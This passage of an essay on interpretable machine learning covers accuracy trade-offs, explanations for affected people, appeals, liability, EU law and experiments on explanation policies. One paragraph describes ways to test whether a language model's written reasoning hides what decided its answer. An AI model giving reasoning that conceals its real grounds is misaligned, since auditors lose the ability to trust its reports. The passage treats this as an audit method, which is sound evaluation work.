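Kästner fully accepts the premise about faithfulness and agrees that explanations may offer little insight. He is more cautious about accuracy. In the slides, he writes that interpretable models have similar accuracy "in many cases", but in the book he writes that people usually expect them to be less accurate for many problems, or at least harder to build. He attributes the points about outside information and human error to Rudin.

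His slides also list drawbacks of interpretable models. They take more work to design and debug, they can use fewer factors and may miss patterns, and a company cannot easily protect a model that anyone can copy. People may also game a model more easily if they can read it, though Kästner does not accept secrecy as a defence. Rudin admits the extra work but thinks a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high. She sees the loss of profit as the main obstacle, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then make public.

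### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Recent comparisons show that whether interpretable models perform worse depends on the data and on what counts as interpretable. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, studied generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature so that a person can inspect every curve. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe that study as strong evidence against the trade-off, although it covered few other kinds of interpretable model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks that found a limited loss in performance from using interpretable models.

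The simplest models do much worse than more complex ones in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data. It rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91 percent. After tuning, linear models scored 919 and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 1532, so LightGBM should beat them about 97 percent of the time. Elo scores count wins regardless of margin, but the margins here were not tiny. On average, the best method's error was 30.6 percent lower than that of the linear models and 8.3 percent lower than LightGBM's.

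Opaque models have also become stronger since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (November 2026) ranked Kumo-Tabular, a large pretrained model for tables, first among 99 methods on 51 data sets.

An average can hide how much the gap varies between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven data sets using a score where 1 is perfect. XGBoost, another combination of many trees, scored 0.716 on one of them, and a simple logistic regression scored 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.638 and the better of the two simple models scored 0.448.

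Some researchers try to make strong models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a modified version of one such model that shows how much weight each training example had in a prediction. The modified model was right 82.87 percent of the time on 55 data sets, compared with 83.33 percent for the best version of the original. But a neural network still determines which examples count as similar, so nobody could work through the model by hand as they could with a scorecard.

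Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for recidivism but not for all tabular data. The newer studies also support Kästner's point about effort. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that the methods designed to produce the smallest models took much longer to train. No method was reliably the best for classification, so an engineer would have to try several.

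### When a simple model cannot do the job

Scorecards need ready-made features such as age or prior arrests, which medical images lack. Rudin thinks researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but many hospitals will be choosing between an opaque model and no model. Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are useful here even if they do not reproduce the model's computation. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. Doctors who can predict this have some idea of when to rely on the model.

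This defence is convincing as long as somebody checks that the explanations help. Rudin herself describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment, in X-ray images, and says that even an explainable model would have exposed the problem. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues which found that explanations can fail to reveal such shortcuts. *Data over dialogue* (2025) adds that researchers have neglected justification. A doctor needs grounds for accepting a diagnosis, and a heat map of what influenced the model is not enough to provide them.

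A scorecard cannot replace a language model either. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and an auditor has to test whether that reasoning is faithful. Rao's theorem does not show that it is unfaithful, because the reasoning covers a single answer and not every input. One test is to add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning has left out something that decided the result. The auditor can also remove a fact that the reasoning presents as essential and see whether the answer changes. Passing such tests on a few hundred questions would be some evidence of faithfulness on similar questions, but not a guarantee for the next one.

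### How an engineer might decide

An engineer choosing a model should first consider the stakes. For film recommendations, an opaque model with a few debugging tools is probably fine. In bail decisions, someone who loses their liberty has a strong claim to a model that others can fully check, and Kästner and Rudin would both start with an interpretable model.

The engineer next considers whether the features mean anything to people. If they do, the engineer can follow the advice in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) to start with simple models, add complexity gradually and measure the gain from each step. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This requirement is easier to meet than the rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021),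 which would bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer could prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. An engineer can hardly prove that nobody could find a better interpretable model than the one they report.

Who has to check the result also matters. A developer with access to the data can test a doubtful explanation, but a judge with ten minutes per case cannot. If an outside auditor does the checking, the engineer should provide the model itself, or at least a way to submit test cases, so that the auditor doesn't have to guess the model's behavior from a surrogate.

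Suppose an opaque model is two percentage points more accurate than the best interpretable one. It makes 20 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 cases, which could save lives in cancer screening. In a bail system, the same gain might disappear if staff enter data wrongly and nobody can tell from the score. The engineer also has to ask which mistakes the model avoids, because jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime lower accuracy by the same amount.

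## Explaining decisions to the people affected, and answering for them

Many people whose loans, jobs or freedom depend on a model don't know that a model is involved. In *Transparency and Accountability*, Kästner reports a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues in which 62 percent of Facebook users did not know that Facebook selects the posts they see. When a friend's posts were missing, they often assumed that the friend had excluded them. They were surprised and angry when they found out, but later they were as satisfied with Facebook as before and used it more actively. Kästner also mentions managers who did not know that a screening tool was discarding applicants for jobs they were trying to fill.

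Kästner advises designers to decide deliberately whether to reveal a model. People may feel deceived if they discover a hidden model, and they cannot appeal a decision they don't know was made. Disclosure can be as simple as the label "we think you'll like" or a button that shows what the system filtered out. The Facebook study suggests that disclosure does a company little harm, although someone who has lost a job because of a screening tool may be harder to placate.

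### Choosing an explanation and testing it

Kästner offers no template for explaining a decision to end users, because designs depend on the task and methods are still emerging. He starts with the explanation's goal, which can be to help someone work with a model, support an appeal, or give people a sense of autonomy and dignity. The stakes determine how much effort the explanation deserves. A spelling checker may need no explanation, or only enough for users to report its mistakes. For a loan or bail decision, he recommends explicit explanations that include how certain the model is, and notes that people may trust an inherently interpretable model more.

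The designer then has to test the explanation with users. Kästner suggests measuring whether they know when to challenge or overturn a decision. A team that wants to support appeals could put a wrong age in a test record and see how many people find it.

Dignity is harder to test. The lecture slides *Transparency and Accountability*, by Kästner and Eunsuk Kang, cite a 2018 study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues in which people felt in control even when the settings did nothing. A company that only asks users whether they feel in control could therefore mistake a fake setting for a real one.

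Users may also want something other than the reasons for one prediction. Kästner describes a study of what doctors wanted to know before trusting a system that assesses cancer from medical images. (He calls them radiologists, but they asked about glands and the surrounding tissue, which suggests they were pathologists.) They asked how the system compared with human experts, which cases it found difficult, what data its developers had trained it on, and whether it had information they lacked. They also asked whether it graded cancers more severely than their colleagues did, and whether its designers had tried harder to avoid missed cancers or false alarms.

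A heat map of one image doesn't help answer any of these questions. Most of the answers would come from the developers' test results and design decisions, which a company could publish without any explanation technique. Patients may have different questions. Kästner lists a 2023 study by Michal Luria in which users mostly asked about privacy rather than individual decisions.

### When people use an explanation to game the model

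Companies often worry that people will exploit explanations. An applicant who learns that a credit model uses their bank balance could raise the balance by borrowing money for a week. Kästner replies that a model is easy to game when it relies on weak proxies, and that secrecy gives limited protection because people can learn a lot by submitting inputs and watching the results. Charging for each prediction slows them down but doesn't stop them.

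Kästner prefers features that are causally related to the outcome. If students can get a good grade only by doing the work, those who try to game the grading will have to do it. The slides use the short CORELS rule list for predicting arrest as an example of a model that is hard to game, because nobody can change their age or past offences.

However, those rules give a defendant very little to act on. A 19-year-old man whom the list flags because of his age and sex can only wait to get older. An engineer who wants explanations to help people improve their prospects needs features that people can change and that matter for the outcome, such as completing vocational training. Some tasks have no such features. Kästner accepts that a company should not explain how to get past a spam filter or a face recognition lock.

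### Appeals need someone who can say yes

A person who receives an explanation may notice wrong data, an unfair reason, or an important circumstance that the model ignored. Noticing the problem helps only if somebody can review and change the decision. Kästner's slides include a 2019 complaint by the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson, whose wife had received a lower credit limit than he had on Apple's credit card. A representative told her that the company was not discriminating and it was "just the algorithm". Apple raised her limit after she complained, but the staff she spoke to could not tell her what had gone wrong, and other customers with the same problem would have had to complain too.

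Kästner recommends that companies set up an appeals process with enough staff. He acknowledges that companies automate decisions because people are slow and expensive, and that human reviewers may bring back the bias and inconsistency the model was supposed to remove. But he cites sociologists who argue that bureaucracies need local officials with some discretion, because no rule fits every case. Engineers should therefore consider whether oversight is a cost of doing business responsibly. If a company cannot afford it, the product may not be viable in its planned form.

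Reviewing appeals may cost less than companies fear. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a model that the French welfare agency uses to predict fraud. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency selects about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. If all 100,000 appealed and each appeal took an hour, about 60 full-time reviewers could handle them. A social network that removes millions of posts a day could not review each removal as carefully.

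The experts generally thought people need an explanation before they can contest a decision, but several doubted that individual appeals would help much in this case. One said that a claimant "doesn't stand a chance" because the choice of indicators had biased the whole system against people like her. A reviewer who applies the same policy would reach the same result, however clear the explanation. The experts suggested collective challenges, such as class actions, which can target a pattern of decisions. In his slides, Kästner asks whether it would be better to audit the model and the decision process than to hear individual appeals. A public agency probably needs both audits and appeals, since auditing the model will not reveal that one person's income was mistyped.

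### Who answers for the harm

A defendant might learn from an explanation that a risk tool used the wrong age. The fault could lie with the clerk who typed it, the court that failed to check it, or the company whose software accepted it. Kästner says that there is no clear general answer to who is responsible in such cases, and that software developers have mostly avoided liability for their bugs.

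Kästner rejects blaming the algorithm or the data, because people decided how well the model had to work, how to test it, and what would happen when it was wrong. Designers should always assume that a prediction may be wrong, so a wrong prediction does not excuse them for building a system without safeguards.

He makes the same point in his slides with Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, taken from a 2020 literature review by Maranke Wieringa. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The conduct is that of people, so a company could show a court exactly how its model computed a score and still have to justify selling the model for use in bail hearings.

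Kästner holds whoever builds a product mainly responsible for it, including any models bought from others. A car manufacturer is liable for a car it delivers with defective tyres, and he thinks a company that builds on somebody else's language model should expect the same. The company can ask the supplier for contractual assurances, but it usually has to accept the full risk. The comparison is imperfect, because a car manufacturer can test tyres before fitting them, whereas a supplier can change an online model after the product is on sale. It still makes sense to hold the company responsible, because customers are even less able to check the model, and the company can at least test the product regularly, limit what the model may do, or choose another supplier.

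Developers disagree about who within a company is responsible. In a 2018 Stack Overflow survey with more than 60,000 responses, 58 percent said upper management is ultimately responsible for code that does something unethical. Yet 80 percent said developers have an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code.

### The law in late 2026

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not they used a model. In his slides, Kästner calls these explanations generic and ineffective against discrimination, though they may help people find wrong data. His chapter, which he last updated in June 2024, is out of date on European law. He writes that a right to explanation appeared in earlier drafts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice found such a right in the law as enacted. In that case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*,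 a phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data had led to the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that a company might give a counterfactual explanation, describing how different data would have changed the result.

The EU AI Act, which Kästner calls upcoming, is now law. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for many such systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Those sections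 include the requirement for human oversight that Kästner expected. Article 86 is outside them, so it still appears to apply from August 2026. But the delayed sections define which systems are high-risk, so people probably cannot make much use of Article 86 before December 2027.

### Writing rules for explanations

A legal right to an explanation does not stop companies from giving useless ones, so Kästner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Yale tried to write better rules. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes their ten-week project, which paired two undergraduates. Each week for seven weeks, a sociology student drafted a policy, and a computer science student tried to comply with it for systems that predicted, for example, loan defaults or heart disease. She often also wrote a deliberately bad explanation that met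 the rules, to find loopholes.

The students' early drafts were vague or too strict. One asked developers to report the model's "confidence", and the engineering side could not tell whether this meant the model's own score, its accuracy or something else. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, too little room for the necessary information. The students dropped both requirements.

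They also found that they disagreed about what makes a good explanation. The engineering student first explained a prediction of heart disease by the patient's age and sex. The policy side preferred a later version that included cholesterol, because patients could do something about it. Nobody had written this preference into the policy. But both sides could recognise a bad explanation from the first week, before they agreed on what a good one would contain.

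In the sixth week, Nahar and colleagues realised that a SHAP chart or an accuracy figure does not show whether a patient understands the explanation. They concluded that developers would often need studies with human subjects as evidence of compliance. This matches Kästner's advice to test explanations with users, and makes such testing something a regulator could ask for. The researchers present their draft from week seven as a great improvement, but point out that it did not require developers to show that their explanations worked.

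They nevertheless wrote that "practical and effective regulation for AI applications is attainable". Their evidence is that a small team with expert mentors agreed on several reasonable drafts, though not on a single policy it would widely recommend. The student who complied with the rules had also helped shape them and could ask what they meant at two meetings a week, while most developers will have only the rules' text.

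### Testing the rules on 194 developers

Several of the same researchers, including Kästner, then ran two experiments with developers who had not helped write the rules. The 194 participants were graduate students, and most of those in the first experiment had worked as software engineers or data scientists. They had to explain a tool that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in smartphone photographs and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Each student in the first experiment wrote one global and two local explanations, chose the audience, and assessed whether the explanations complied with a policy. The researchers designed the task to take about eight hours.

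In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six policies at random. The short version was a single sentence calling for clear and accessible explanations, taken from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The long version added a list of specific requirements. Each version came with the purpose of preserving people's dignity, the purpose of helping people work with the model, or no stated purpose. Students had to discuss their compliance but did not lose marks for failing to comply.

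The researchers judged how many solutions met each requirement:

| Requirement | Solutions that met it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the model's accuracy | 82% |
| Explanation of individual predictions that a machine-learning expert could follow | 68% |
| General description of the system and the model's role | 61% |
| Explanations that are clear and accessible to end users | 2% |

Only 3 percent of the students' solutions were meant solely for technical readers, while 81 percent included medical professionals among their intended readers and 48 percent included patients. Yet 98 percent included a picture with highlighted pixels or boxes, often without saying how to read it, and 79 percent gave Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance. The researchers had expected a good explanation to state what the rating means, that it might be wrong, and what to do next. A patient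 might need only a few sentences saying that the photo shows signs of eye damage from diabetes, that the test is sometimes wrong, and that an eye doctor should check.

The longer policy made students more likely to mention the model's limitations, ways to reduce them, and how to report problems, but most still did not comply with these requirements. The longer policy had no detectable effect on whether end users could understand the explanations. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the system, although every version of the policy required it. That is a serious omission for accountability, since patients need to know where to complain.

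The stated purpose also had almost no effect, except that students whose policy mentioned working with the model discussed its limitations more often (p = 0.005). The researchers tested nine requirements, and a standard correction for that many tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0056, so this result only just passes.

Tjaden (2025) analysed the same 124 submissions in *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* and also found poor explanations, so his paper is not independent confirmation. The numbers also depend heavily on the analyst. Tjaden counted fairness or subgroup tests in 50 percent of solutions, while the later analysis found separate results for subgroups in 21 percent. He also found that 58 percent of students with the short policy claimed their explanation served its purpose, compared with 28 percent of those with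 the long one, even though only the long policy called for evidence of this.

Students were poor judges of their own work. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible, and the researchers agreed with two of them. The long policy set an eighth-grade reading level, suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds, but no one supplied credible evidence of meeting it, such as a readability score. Even a good score would not have proved much. The common Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the school grade as

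$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The sentence "The kappa is high" has four words and five syllables, so its readability score is 0.7, below first-grade level, but few patients would know what it means. Readability scores can detect long words and sentences, but the only way to find out whether readers understand a text is to test it with them.

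In the second experiment, 70 students received a policy with stronger enforcement and the threat of a sanction. More of them complied formally, and some added next steps for patients or told nurses what quality of photograph the tool needs. But the explanations still contained too much jargon and information, and most remained unsuitable for patients and medical professionals.

The researchers found four recurring failures across both experiments. Some explanations were technically flawed or hard to interpret, some contained medical jargon, and some did not account for how a clinic would use the result. The most common failure was writing for developers instead of end users. In the first experiment, the researchers found only three descriptions that a broad audience could understand.

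These results have limits. The students were early in their careers and knew little about the disease, whereas professional developers of medical devices would probably know more about their users. The students had also practised with anchors in a lab before the assignment, which may explain why 63 percent used them. Some compared policies with each other, which could have hidden differences between the groups. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, and they acknowledge that their expertise may have made them harsher than patients or nurses would be. This is unlikely to account for a compliance rate of 2 percent, but a study with patients could show which explanations mislead them.

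The experiments also don't show that rules are useless. Specific demands increased compliance, and every student had some policy, so there was no comparison group without one. All 70 students in the second experiment faced enforcement, so its effect can only be estimated by comparing them with the earlier group. The more convincing finding is that students complied most with requirements they already knew how to meet. They could calculate accuracy and run an explanation library, but nobody had taught them how to find out what a nurse needs to know.

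The researchers therefore recommend that policymakers name concrete methods, such as user interviews and controlled tests, and state what counts as evidence. They want teachers to make students revise their explanations after criticism and compare what different readers need. Developers could try out their explanations much as medical students practise on actors who play patients.

They also suggest using language models to criticise drafts or play the part of a patient. This would be cheap and could reveal mistakes that developers miss in their own work. But a language model can interpret terms like "Cohen's kappa", so it may not flag them as unfamiliar to patients. Developers should use it to improve a draft before they show it to patients.
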